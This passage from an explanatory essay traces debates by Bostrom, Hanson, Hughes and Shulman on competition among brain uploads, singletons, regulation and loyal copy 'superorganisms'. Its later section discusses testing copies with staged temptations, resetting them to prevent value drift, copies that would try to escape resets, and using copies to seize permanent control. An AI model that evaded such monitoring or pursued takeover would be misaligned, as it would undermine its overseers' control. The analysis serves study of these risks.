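Bostrom's list of enjoyable things also includes scientific discovery, which is work. If the most productive scientists are those who love their subject, competition will preserve their pleasure in it. The scenario is bleak partly because he assumed, without argument, that the work would be drab. Drab work is often the easiest to automate, so uploads might be left with the more interesting jobs, though this is not guaranteed.

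### How copying removes the brakes on population

Both scenarios require strong competition, but people in rich countries now have plenty of time for dancing. Like Hanson, Bostrom thought that people's inherited tastes no longer lead them to leave as many descendants as they could, and he called this mismatch an *evolutionary disequilibrium*. A man who wanted as many children as possible would spend his spare time donating to sperm banks. Very few men do this, because hardly anyone strongly wants reproductive success for its own sake.

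If technology and society stayed exactly as they are for long enough, people might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of contraception. A culture that opposed birth control might spread sooner than either. In his later essay *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom noted that the Hutterites had kept growing despite high defection rates. So far, their large families have more than made up for the children who leave.

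Copying would also let the population grow faster than human reproduction allows. Bostrom thought the number of uploads might double within days, and he cited Hanson's essay for the claim that incomes would then fall.

He added that a welfare state could not prevent it while copying remained free. Suppose a government promises every upload 10 a year in a country with an annual output of 1 billion, and a population of a thousand uploads doubles every week. After 17 weeks there are 131 million uploads, entitled to a total of 1.31 billion a year. Even if the economy doubled every year, output would by then be only about 1.25 billion.

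Bostrom wrote that population growth could approach "near infinity". This is too strong, because factories would still have to build hardware for every copy. In 2002, he had written more carefully that uploads could reproduce almost instantly if resources were readily available.

The argument up to this point is mostly Hanson's. Bostrom used it to explain why we can infer little about the long run from two centuries of rising incomes.

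### Could play survive as a signal?

People also danced and told jokes in the Stone Age, when they were much closer to evolutionary balance and often short of food, so these habits must have had some evolutionary benefit. One common explanation is that they signal qualities that are hard to see directly. A peacock's huge tail shows that he is healthy, because a sick peacock could not carry it. Similarly, a lawyer who plays the violin beautifully shows that she has ability and time to spare. If such habits evolved as signals, they might survive among uploads for the same reason, and conscious minds might survive with them.

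Bostrom found this hard to rule out, but he gave three reasons to doubt it. One is that many showy displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Copying would remove only some of the demand for display, since people also show off to rivals and allies. Somebody also has to pay for each copy, and buyers could select for display much as peahens do when choosing mates. In YakWaxx's 1997 sketch, for example, others choose whom to copy partly for a sense of humour.

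He also expected advanced beings to find ways of proving what they are like that use fewer resources. Professional lenders already look at bank statements more than at expensive watches. An auditor who could examine an upload's mind directly might certify that she was honest or clever, and the certificate would be hard to fake but easy to show. Copying makes this reason stronger than Bostrom said, since a client who has already employed one copy of a lawyer does not need the next copy to display her talents.

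Finally, a signal can be costly without having any value in itself. Rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth at potlatch ceremonies. Gang violence and the pursuit of fashion may also be displays. Future minds might go on signalling, but Bostrom suggested that their displays could have little value, more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

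Together, these reasons mean that signalling can't be relied on to preserve music and jokes. But play could also have other economic benefits. If joking with colleagues makes a team work better, competition would preserve it for the same reason it preserves a profitable day off.

### Extinction and a shrinking share

Competitors can beat a way of life by taking its resources until nobody is left to practise it. They can also beat it by growing faster. Its followers may then keep their numbers and wealth indefinitely while becoming a shrinking share of the total.

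Suppose one group spends part of its income on hobbies, and its wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. A second group spends nothing on hobbies, and its wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. The hobbyists start with 99 per cent of the wealth, and nobody steals anything.

| Year | Hobbyists' wealth | Others' wealth | Hobbyists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 19,000 | 1,300 | 94% |
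| 239 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 50% |
| 500 | 2.6 billion | 390 billion | under 1% |

After 500 years the hobbyists are more than two million times richer than they were at the start, but they own almost nothing compared with everyone else. Hanson had something like this in mind when he told people who dislike copying to get used to leaving a rich but marginalised lineage.

Bostrom counted it as a disaster even if the hobbyists were safe, because the others, like a fire, would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have used for something more meaningful. He seems to have become firmer on this point since 2002, when he wrote that whether a falling share amounted to a whimper depended on how much potential it wasted.

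The earlier version is easier to defend. If the others create wealth that would not have existed without them, the hobbyists lose nothing and may gain from trade. Bostrom accepted this elsewhere in the paper, where he noted that non-sentient robots that owned property could leave eudaemonic agents with more resources in total but a smaller share. The hobbyists do lose when both groups compete for something finite. Growth at 5 per cent cannot continue for ever, and when it ends, whoever got to the unclaimed resources first will have them. Strict property rights would protect only what the hobbyists already owned.

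The two men also used different baselines. Hanson asked whether people in the marginal lineage would be worse off than people are today, and they would not be. Bostrom compared the future with the best one that could have come about, as his definition of existential risk requires.

### Preventing unwelcome variants

Bostrom considered the reply that the new agents deserve the resources if they are fitter. He answered that a plague that killed every mammal would also have proved fitter, but nobody would call that outcome good. He thought people could prevent the bad outcomes either by stopping non-eudaemonic agents from arising or by changing the conditions that determine which agents multiply.

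Copying errors are easy to prevent, because a technician can compare a copy with its original several times before running it, and error-correcting codes can reduce mistakes to almost nothing. But new kinds of character can also appear when people combine modules from different minds, add new abilities, hear new ideas or grow older. A society could exclude all of these only by banning experiment and enhancement and never reorganising itself. Bostrom thought such an unchanging world undesirable in itself.

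Bostrom argued that even perfect prevention would fail. He thought it safe to assume that at least a few people alive today would upload, copy themselves many times and happily give up leisure or outsource their minds to get ahead. He could see no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. This is Hanson's point about the few willing uploads, and it does not depend on mutation. Bostrom still kept prevention as a supplement for clear and specific dangers, such as powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

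### Taxes, markets and property

The alternative was to make eudaemonic lives profitable. A ban on outsourcing would be crude and expensive, since many tasks are best done that way. Bostrom preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that stay whole, so that people outsource only where the gain is greatest.

Suppose a worker with no hobbies earns 100 a year and one with hobbies earns 80. Both need 60 to live and put the rest towards new copies, which cost 400 each. The first kind grows by 10 per cent a year and the second by 5 per cent. If the two are equally numerous, a government can equalise their growth by taking 10 from each worker without hobbies and giving it to one with hobbies. Both then have 30 to invest and grow by 7.5 per cent. If hobbyists outnumber the others ten to one, the tax has to be about 18 to equalise growth, because each payment is split among ten people.

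Bostrom argued that a government would need to act only against non-eudaemonic agents that reduced the total room for eudaemonic life. Many others could be useful to humans without threatening to replace them, as other species are.

An economist might object that the subsidy is unnecessary because people who value hobbies and conscious company can spend their own money on them, just as people today take holidays without governments having to tax investment to encourage it. Bostrom gave three answers to this objection.

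Property rights may fail to protect eudaemonic agents, because non-eudaemonic agents could become powerful enough to rob them, either by a coup or more quietly by getting laws passed in their own favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they would be less productive, so Bostrom expected them to lose more than they gained. Most of the universe is also still unowned, and would go to whoever reached it first.

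People may also stop valuing what they value now. If one hobbyist in a hundred loses interest each year, the group shrinks unless as many people take up the hobby. In a footnote, Bostrom suggested a precaution he called a safety pact. Before modifying herself, an upload authorizes a trusted agent, perhaps a copy of herself from before the change, to undo it if she becomes someone she would not have approved of. This might work well against accidental changes, but it protects less against competition, because a family that keeps reversing profitable changes will lose business to one that doesn't.

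His last answer concerns free riders. Suppose a million people would each be willing to pay 100 to ensure that eudaemonic beings exist in the distant future, and a fund that secured this would cost them 10 each. Everyone would be better off if everyone paid. But a single contribution is a millionth of the fund and makes no noticeable difference, so each person keeps the 10 and the fund never starts. The market could still supply hobbies that people enjoy themselves, but it would not secure the survival of eudaemonic lives after everyone who might have paid for it is gone.

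### A detour through war

Bostrom then weakened his own case for extinction. He considered a collapse of property rights and a general war over resources. Ecologists would normally expect the less efficient of two species in the same niche to die out, but advanced minds, unlike plants and animals, can make alliances. He saw no reason to think that all the eudaemonic agents would ally against all the others.

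Advanced minds might be able to prove their loyalty. If a mind-scan can show what someone intends, and technology can fix that intention, an ally can commit permanently. When war breaks out, each emerging coalition wants as many members as possible and bargains with those who have not yet chosen a side. Some eudaemonic agents may get good terms from the coalition that eventually wins. Its members cannot change sides after the victory, so these agents stay safe forever.

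The bargain depends on timing, because a hobbyist who is a fifth less productive than her neighbour is still worth having as an ally while the outcome is uncertain, but would have much less to offer afterwards. It also requires that permanent commitments be possible and that nobody use a weapon that kills everyone. Under those conditions, extinction is not the natural outcome. Bostrom still thought this a risky way to reach safety, one that would waste a great deal on weapons and cause many deaths. A permanent alliance that has no rivals and enforces basic laws on its members is a kind of world order, which people could try to set up without the war.

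### The singleton

He called such an order a *singleton*, a world with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. That power could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a benevolent superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that ensured its own enforcement. The abstract of *What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) adds that singletons can be good, bad or neutral.

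He wants one because a single country could not carry out the tax policy for long. The country above, where everyone now grows by 7.5 per cent a year, could have an equally large neighbour with no hobbyists and no such tax, which grows by 10 per cent. After a century the neighbour would be ten times as large. The government would have stopped selection between its citizens, but selection would have started again between countries. The taxing country may then lose its territory or give up the policy. If its leaders see this coming, they may give up the policy at the start, and the hobbies would disappear before any rival acts.

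Something like this may have happened already. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the spread of farming as an example. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported far more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. Nobody chose this outcome, and a band that preferred foraging could not preserve it by banning farming on its own land.

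Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also disputes that a single authority is the only protection. Strong cooperation among many states might be enough, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let each community ignore its rivals. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a stable alliance, so cooperation is a weaker objection than the advantage for defenders. If nobody can conquer the country that subsidises hobbyists, it can live as it likes however large its neighbour becomes, but the neighbour can still claim everything outside both countries. Good defences could therefore prevent the country's extinction without stopping its share from falling. Bostrom's claim that only a singleton can control evolution relies heavily on his view that the falling share is also a disaster.

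A singleton would also have to control competition among its own members. Bostrom expected it to need separate tax codes for different kinds of agent, and perhaps a ban on the most dangerous kinds. He said little about who would write those codes. Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* observes that conflicts among groups within a state drive its policies. If every copy had a vote, a family of a hundred million copies could vote to abolish the tax restraining it. The constitution would need protection from its own voters, which would bring the singleton closer to the regimes that people fear.

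Another difficulty is that colonists might break the rules once they were light-years away. Bostrom regarded this as a technical problem. He suggested that every colony ship should carry minds with a fundamental desire to obey the basic laws and to pass on that desire, and that the singleton could delay colonisation until it had the technology to make such minds. He was also fairly relaxed about the politics. He noted that human societies have historically tended to merge into larger units, and that better surveillance or a series of catastrophes could speed this up.

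Bostrom's 2002 paper lists two forms of this remedy among its dangers. A misguided world government that stops progress is one of the crunches, and a repressive global regime is one of the shrieks. In 2004 he acknowledged that a singleton could make oppression worldwide and permanent, and he treated the question of what to promote now as a separate one. He explained in *The Future of Humanity* that in the past, a country that stopped its own growth would eventually face stronger competitors who could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no competitors, which would let it protect violinists but would also let its mistakes persist. New methods of surveillance might also make it safe from revolt.

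Bostrom put no probability on any of this. Assadi gives a way to set a lower limit, if one assumes that competition must determine the future whenever there is no world government, no strong cooperation and no strong advantage for defenders. The chance of such a future is then at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who gives each an even chance of occurring, supposing the others have failed, gets ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. To get below 1 per cent, they would have to give each a chance of nearly 80 per cent. Assadi is estimating the chance of a future that almost nobody would have chosen, and leaves open whether it would be bad.

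## The dispute with James Hughes over politics and population control, 2004–2006

Hanson's 1994 essay includes a few pages of political advice. He expected voters who were already upset about genetic engineering and foreign workers to react much worse to competition from "machine-people" with strange values. He thought they might demand a ban on uploading or copying, but that a ban would only postpone the change unless every country joined it. Even under a world government, he thought, people might copy uploads in secret.

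Hanson wrote that if voters forced politicians to act, the politicians should tax uploads and copies instead of banning them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without uploads. This was his fallback in case people ignored his advice to diversify their wealth, for instance by owning shares in the firms that lend to uploads.

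He also argued against delay, because computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held uploading back. Suppose a law postpones uploading for ten years and the price of hardware halves every two years. When the law lapses, the first uploads can buy 32 times as many copies for the same money as ten years earlier, and may fill nearly every job before anyone else has uploaded. Hanson concluded that delay would make the change more unequal and more sudden, and that a sudden change carried a greater risk of war. This assumes that nobody uses the ten years well, but a government could use them to spread share ownership, for example.

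Finally, he wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people. He observed that short people could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Revolts are more common where groups live apart. He therefore advised against sending uploads into space, treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. The warning about taxes limits his own fallback, a tax on uploads that would have to support everyone who lost a job without provoking the uploads who paid it.

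### Forecast or recommendation?

James Hughes belonged to the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to extend human abilities, and wanted to move its politics to the left. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he complained that much of the movement's politics came from "elitist, male, American libertarianism" and had little to offer people worried about fairness and safety. His book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) criticised Hanson's essay on similar grounds. Hughes described an enormous population of uploads living on subsistence wages and ruled by a few of the most successful, and called this a "dismal, elitist utopia".

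Hanson came across the passage in March 2006 and replied on a transhumanist mailing list. The edited exchange appeared as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hanson said he had mainly tried to forecast what would happen and had said little about what anyone should do about it.

The essay supports Hanson on the ruling elite. The closest it comes to describing one is a remark that uploads might differ so much in speed and body that some would be "gods" compared with others, but it doesn't say that these uploads would govern anybody. Hughes was also wrong that Hanson had dismissed redistribution, since the essay proposes a tax. His milder complaint, that Hanson accepted redistribution only grudgingly, is fair, because the abstract suggests taxes as what to do "at worse".

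Most of the essay is a forecast, but Hanson also tells readers in the abstract that they would do better to accept uploads than to delay them, and in the closing pages he asks engineers to help speed up the technology. Hughes was entitled to argue with these recommendations, although they don't show that Hanson was pleased about low wages.

Hanson said he had started from a low-regulation baseline, as economists usually do. He had thought a little about regulating uploads in 1994, found it messy, and left it out. This is a good reason to leave regulation out of a first model, but a weaker defence of his advice against delay, which he gave before comparing many of the alternatives.

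Hughes found the omission revealing, particularly because Hanson had just given a talk in Oxford on the same scenario without mentioning a political remedy. Hanson later wrote in *Disagreement Case Study* that he had yet to meet anyone else who read him as Hughes did, but he accepted that his text might carry messages he wasn't aware of.

Hughes had a more practical worry about share ownership. Although he owned mutual funds, he didn't trust the elites who would manage the change, and he asked Hanson to consider the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day. Hanson had advised people to sell part of their future wages, but this protects those who own little else only if they sell early. An investor might pay a young driver $50,000 today for a share of her lifetime earnings, but not once everyone expects an upload to take her job. Hughes preferred a basic income guarantee, a regular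 payment to everyone. He said he would also welcome a plan to give fund shares to people in both rich and poor countries, if that was what Hanson had in mind.

### Could laws stop the selection?

Hughes accepted that employers would like workers who never rest or organise, but he proposed changing what competition rewards. Laws had ended serfdom and company towns, he argued, and new ones could ban drugs or chips that make workers loyal, cap the working week at 50 hours, and require every upload to spend at least 30 per cent of its computing time on personal life. He also favoured limits on copying, and strong measures to slow the transition if the economy began doubling every few weeks. Without such policies, he feared that people could drift into living as drones in a hive.

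Hanson answered that uploads would earn low wages and undergo Darwinian selection unless governments imposed population controls far harsher than China's. To keep wages far above the cost of making an upload, a government would have to prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing.

The earlier example of a country with a fixed stock of capital shows why. Copying there continued until 64 million workers earned 15 each. If the government sets a minimum wage of 30, employers hire only 8 million, so seven out of eight copies are never made. At a minimum wage of 60, employers hire only one million.

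Hughes asked why, in that case, population control wasn't the only way to raise human wages too. The supply of human workers responds more slowly to higher wages than the supply of uploads would, since nobody can copy a trained human docker overnight. Hughes agreed that regulation would reduce the number of uploads and didn't mind. He compared it with compulsory schooling, which stopped parents profiting from their children's labour and so gave them less reason to have large families.

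Hanson's reply works less well against the rule on personal time. Suppose Cleo's copies would otherwise work all the time for 15 a year. Under the rule, each does 70 per cent as much work for the same pay, so a full year of legal work costs clients about 21.4. Clients buy less of it, and the country ends up with about 31 million copies instead of 64 million. But each remaining copy has nearly a third of her life to herself, and the rule stops rivals from selling their free time, even if they would gladly do so.

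The rule would not stop selection altogether. A copy who spends her free hours reading case law will win clients from one who spends them dancing, and the rule does nothing to make a liking for dancing more common. After many rounds of copying, the copies could still have their free hours but have gradually lost the wish to enjoy them.

### Ten thousand copies of John Smith

Hanson's main doubt was whether anyone could enforce such laws. He imagined that the hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100. An upload called John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1,000,000 a year, while making 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus whatever it costs to hide the computers.

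John saves up to $990,000 a year by cheating. If inspectors catch one such business in ten each year, the fine would have to exceed $9.9 million before cheating stopped paying on average. Nor would he have resentful employees to report him. Hanson presumed that the copies wouldn't complain, since they want the business to succeed as much as John does. (A copy who has worked for ten years at a hundredth of the legal wage might feel differently.)

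Hanson wrote that to catch John, a government might have to inspect every computer that could run an upload reasonably efficiently, or estimate how many people each product takes to make and investigate firms that appear to have too few. It would also need every other government to cooperate, because John could move to a "free wage zone" abroad. Hanson concluded that this would require global governance, and Hughes replied, "Here we agree." Hughes later recommended Bostrom's paper on human evolution, which discusses a singleton, as a more careful response to Hanson than his own.

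Hanson guessed that regulation could raise wages to at most ten times the unregulated level, from perhaps $1 a year to $10. He gave no calculation to support this limit. At $10, John could still cut his costs by nine-tenths, though he would save only $90,000.

The rule on personal time would be much easier to enforce than a high minimum wage. To get the same work done, John could run 10,000 copies legally for 70 per cent of the time or 7,000 illegally without a break. At $1 a year per copy, breaking the rule saves him $3,000 a year, which may not cover the cost of hiding the computers. Hanson's example is therefore strong evidence against a high minimum wage but weak evidence against a rule on personal time, which would do the most to protect ordinary human pleasures.

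Hughes thought cheaper surveillance would help. He drove above the speed limit every day but had received only two tickets in ten years, because catching everyone would take too many police. With tracking devices in cars, the state could fine every speeder, and the public would then have to decide what limit it really wanted. He hoped for a similar debate about uploads, weighing security against privacy, although he granted that democracies can make that choice badly. His comparison understates the difficulty, because speeding happens on public roads and John's workers could be in a locked room.

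Some inspection might be necessary even without wage laws. Giulio Prisco, another transhumanist who commented on the debate, shared Hanson's fear that people would use uploads as slaves. Hanson later used this danger to argue against minimum wages. In the blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he quoted the economist Paul Krugman, who traced Russian serfdom mainly to the sixteenth century, when new land made labour scarce and free workers expensive. Slavery is profitable only if a worker's free wage is well above the cost of keeping him. If an upload costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, many employers will want to keep slaves secretly. Hanson thought it more reliable to let wages fall until slavery offered little profit.

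Low wages would remove much of the profit from slavery but not the other reasons for it, such as extracting secrets or cruelty for its own sake. The remedy would also require every free upload to live near subsistence to protect those that someone might steal. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson agreed that minimum wage laws could raise pay and expected many jurisdictions to regulate many things eventually. But he thought places with costly rules would lose out to places without them.

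### Who are the poor?

Hughes wanted to redistribute from the rich to the poor. Hanson asked him several times whom he meant, since people in this world might be human or upload, rich or poor, and copied rarely or often, which gives eight classes. Hughes answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", regardless of anyone's number or physical form.

An example with invented incomes shows why Hanson wasn't satisfied. A retired human lawyer receives $12,000 a year and needs $10,000 to survive. Ann, an upload who has never copied herself, earns $500. Cleo's ten million copies earn $2 each. Any upload can survive on $1.

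| | Income per person | Income as a multiple of subsistence | Income of the whole copy family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lawyer | $12,000 | 1.2 | $12,000 |
| Ann | $500 | 500 | $500 |
| One of Cleo's copies | $2 | 2 | $20 million |

Cleo's copies have the lowest income per person, the human is poorest relative to what she needs to stay alive, and Ann's family is the poorest family. A tax of ten cents on each of Cleo's copies would raise $1 million for unemployed humans, but it would take money from people who earn $2 to support people who earn thousands. Hanson had made this point in a 1994 footnote, where he described his own proposed tax as one on the poor, paid to the relatively rich.

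Hanson added that uploads whom the law prevents from existing have no income, so in dollar terms they might be the poorest of all. He also argued that a human might be able to escape poverty by uploading, which would make her much cheaper to help. If she refuses, Hanson thought, she has a much weaker claim on other people's money. Hughes partly agreed, because he believed that people who refuse a cure for a disability have a weaker case for special accommodation. But he worried about a politics that described everyone who stayed human as undeserving.

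Hughes thought he could favour a roughly equal society without settling all this first. But he took the question of copy families seriously, and said it threatened liberal democracy's assumption that each person is one separate, continuous individual. He suggested a legislature with two houses, one representing personalities and the other bodies. Cleo's family would have one vote in the first house and ten million in the second.

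Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people because they would quickly diverge, though he thought nobody should be very confident about this. His later post *Em Redistribution* predicts that each family would mostly handle inequality among its own members, leaving only comparisons between families. If so, Ann might get help before any of Cleo's copies did.

### Is it good to create more lives?

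Hughes and Hanson disagreed most deeply about the copies that a population limit would prevent from being made. Hughes held that only existing people have rights. He thought society should make everyone who will exist as happy as possible, but has no obligation to bring anyone into existence. On this view, a law that leaves a country with 8 million comfortable uploads instead of 64 million poor ones does not wrong the 56 million who are never created.

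Hanson thought that creating a being whose life is worth living is a good act. He was glad that others had created him and thought they deserved praise for it. He therefore counted the missing 56 million as a drawback of high wages, though he said this drawback need not be decisive.

Hughes asked whether Hanson accepted what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Hanson replied that it had never seemed repugnant to him. Some philosophers defend the conclusion, including Huemer (2008), who argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* that opposition to it rests on a bare intuition, which several influences may distort.

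The repugnant conclusion is that some number of poor lives would be enough to outweigh the well-paid ones, but 64 million may be too few, so accepting it doesn't settle what to do about wages. Suppose a well-paid upload's life contains 20 units of well-being and a poor one's contains 5. The 8 million well-paid uploads have 160 million units in total and the 64 million poor ones have 320 million, so someone who cares about the total should let copying continue. If a poor life contains only 2 units, the 64 million have 128 million, and the same person should support the minimum wage.

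Much therefore depends on how good the copies' lives are, and selection makes that harder to judge. The most copied people would be those readiest to accept a hard life, and nearly all of them would presumably say they were glad to exist. Their testimony is some evidence that their lives are good, but competition would have produced the same answer even if they were mistaken.

Selection also affects intuitions about the theory itself. A commenter on Hanson's 2007 post wanted to maximise a mixture of total and average well-being, weighted by whatever preferences evolution had given people, because he could find no better source for the weights. Uploads descended from those eager to copy themselves could reason the same way, but evolution would have given them weights that favoured larger populations.

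### Brin's assessment

The novelist David Brin, whose *Kiln People* imagines a world of short-lived copies, commented on the published debate. He complained that neither man had tried to restate the other's position until the other accepted it. He thought Hughes had been unfair in blaming Hanson for the news he brought, since someone has to work out what would happen before anyone can prescribe remedies. (Brin then attributed to Hanson a complaint about unaccountable elites that Hughes had made.)

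He sided with Hughes on several points. He liked the idea of a legislature that represents different kinds of person, and he agreed that unsolved questions about identity were a reason to introduce copying cautiously. But he was much less willing than Hughes or Hanson to treat uploads as equals, and would consider rights for simulated people only after they had helped solve the problems of the physical world.

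Brin drew a comparison with the early sea, where simple conditions favoured creatures that spawned in huge numbers and left their young to chance. Life on land was more complicated and favoured parents who invested heavily in a few offspring. He suggested that the owners of the computers could tax rapid copying, as Hanson had proposed, or make the uploads' world complex and slightly dangerous, so that uploads would benefit from careful upbringing.

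The comparison is less helpful for uploads, because a family could train one adult very well for a complicated world and then make a million copies of her.

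## Loyal copies and the emulation economy, 2008–2014

By 2008, a few people could think about uploads as part of their jobs. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Hanson was a research associate. In California, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) supported work on the dangers of advanced AI.

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap", which examined the scanning, computing power and other technology that emulation would require. Their estimates suggested that it might be feasible by the middle of the century. The roadmap described a way to emulate a brain from its small parts without much understanding of how it thinks. Hanson had defended the same premise in a few paragraphs in 1994. Economists could now refer doubters to a technical study and concentrate on the consequences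 of emulation.

### Doubling in weeks

In *The economics of brain emulations*, Hanson (2009) complained that technologists foresee machines in some detail and then use amateur intuitions to predict how those machines will affect society. He began his own prediction, in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, with the history of economic growth.

| Era | Time to double | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 |
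| Farming | about 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 |

If the next change resembled the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250. Hanson concluded that the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. (His figures are really a little less dramatic. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months.)

Two jumps are weak evidence for a third, and they don't show what would cause it. Hanson reasoned that an improvement in one small sector could not speed up a whole economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of manufacturing, which was a small part of American output. He thought the cause would have to relieve the shortage of human time and attention, as cheap uploads would.

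His older growth model, in which machines first complement workers and then replace them, gives a slower result that is easier to check. Yearly growth in the model is

(*a* + *αn* + *γp*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*),

where *a* is the yearly improvement in general technology, *n* is the growth of the human population and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The numbers *α*, *β* and *γ* measure how strongly output depends on labour, on ordinary capital and on computers. Hanson set them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. With *a* at 1 per cent, *n* at 1.5 per cent and computer prices that halve every two years (so *p* is about 35 per cent), the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles in 16 years.

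Once computers can do any worker's job, the growth of the workforce depends on the price of computers instead of on human births. The formula becomes

(*a* + (*α* + *γ*)*p*) / (1 − *β* − *α* − *γ*),

which comes to about 45 per cent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. If customers insist on human beings for some services, so that 0.05 of labour's 0.25 stays with people, the doubling time is 27 months.

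In this version of the model, technology improves at a fixed pace however large the economy gets. In the 2008 article, Hanson expected faster economic growth to increase spending on computers, which would make them improve faster. The economy could double within weeks only with some such feedback as well as cheap uploads.

By then, Hanson thought, an upload's wages would just cover rent for a tiny body and a few cubic centimetres of space, plus occasional spare parts, a few watts of power and a network connection.

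These calculations leave out values, which Hanson discussed only at the end of the article. He wrote that investors would pick the few humans most likely to be flexible, cooperative and productive while living a short, childless and alien life. If docile minds turned out to be the most productive, he thought, the population might consist mainly of "trillions of copies each of a few very docile human minds". Here investors are choosing among existing minds, and he didn't discuss what many further rounds of selection might do.

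Hanson also thought his conclusions would largely hold whether uploads were illegal workers, slaves, tenants who could be evicted from their bodies, or debtors who could be repossessed. That may be true of wages, but it is less true of values, because an owner deciding which slave to copy will look for obedience, while a free upload who decides about her own copies can be as stubborn as she likes if she works for low wages.

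### Why a copy might accept deletion

Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, used the word "superorganism" in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) for a group of related uploads who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argued that such groups would be so productive that they would dominate an unregulated market.

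Part of the gain arises because people do their best work for only a small part of the day. They get tired, bored and distracted, and they sleep. Someone could save an upload's state at her most productive moment, start a copy from it whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. For longer jobs, someone could save a copy again after she had read the case file, then start each part of the work from that state.

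Cleo, the cheap contract lawyer from the earlier examples, charged 15 a year and drafted 100 contracts, or 0.15 per contract. Suppose a loyal group of lawyers has the same running costs of 10, keeps nothing for its members, and drafts 400 contracts a year on the same hardware because every copy is fresh. Its contracts would cost 0.025 each. (The figures are invented.) If the lawyers ran at ordinary human speed and each task took an hour, each computer would also start and delete 8,760 of them a year.

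Most people would object to being one of the 8,760, but Shulman thought some would not, partly because of their views on what it means to survive. Derek Parfit held that what matters is psychological connection and continuity, which a copy can provide. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Shulman reported that more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and that slightly fewer thought the person dies. An upload who agrees with the first group may be as relaxed about deletion as Hanson's forgetful party-goer.

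The survey only partly supports Shulman, because it asks about a copy made from the person who is about to disappear. A copied lawyer at the end of her hour has to find comfort in other copies who share her past but not that hour. Shulman acknowledged this difference.

Other people might accept deletion even though they think of it as death. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times, if other copies took up her projects and commitments. Someone who cares only about results might agree to be replaced by a copy who would do more good.

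Even a fairly selfish upload has a reason to make her copies loyal. Suppose Ann cares about everyone who will descend from her, but not about copies who merely share an ancestor with her. If she splits in two, each copy will care about her own descendants but not about the other copy, so the two may cheat each other. Ann cares about both, so she loses something whichever copy wins. She would therefore like to change herself before she splits so that the two will care about each other. Shulman expected uploads to experiment to find ways to do this.

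### Trust, resets and control

Employers learn slowly whether a stranger they have hired is honest, but with an upload they can run a copy through a thousand staged temptations and inspect its software as it decides. If the copy passes, they can hire fresh copies made from its state before the tests. These will have the same loyalties and no memory of being tested.

A copy's loyalties can still change on the job, as when a guard comes to sympathise with prisoners. Shulman proposed replacing each copy after a short time with a new one from the same saved state, so that no copy lives long enough for its values to drift. Members of a superorganism would agree to this, but self-interested copies would try to escape it.

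Stable loyalty would also let a family of copies limit its numbers to keep its wages up, since no member would secretly take an investor's money to make more copies. The price of legal work could then stay high without patents or police, although the lawyers doing it would keep none of the money. Shulman expected the profits to fund further experiments in training and improving minds.

A government could use the same method to staff an army, a civil service and a police force with billions of copies of one trusted person, and could even assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman noted that the government could use these copies to protect a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

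He also worked out how two governments that distrust each other might enforce a treaty. Each contributes copies to a joint inspection team, which runs inside a program that both sides can examine. Any inspector can raise the alarm independently. The team can send only short public messages, which leave little room for codes, and its members are regularly reset to an earlier state. Each country can then admit the inspectors without fearing that they will pass its secrets to the other. If enough governments joined, they would form a singleton.

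Superorganisms change the balance between two dangers that Bostrom had described. They make it easier for someone with bad values to take over the world, but also easier to form the kind of world order that could stop competition from removing everything people care about.

### What competition between groups would favour

A superorganism has to earn good returns on its wealth, as Hanson's lineages do, but it need not leave each copy enough to make her existence worthwhile. It also saves most of what a long-lived worker spends on rest and company, since an upload who exists for an hour hardly needs either. Wages therefore fall until they just cover the cost of keeping a copy productive for that hour.

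Shulman's argument leaves open what the loyal copies are loyal to. A group devoted to a religion would work as hard as one devoted to its founder or to saving whales. The aims that win at first could therefore be almost accidental, like Alice's dislike of holidays. But over time, a group that spends its profits on saving whales will grow more slowly than one that spends them on making more copies.

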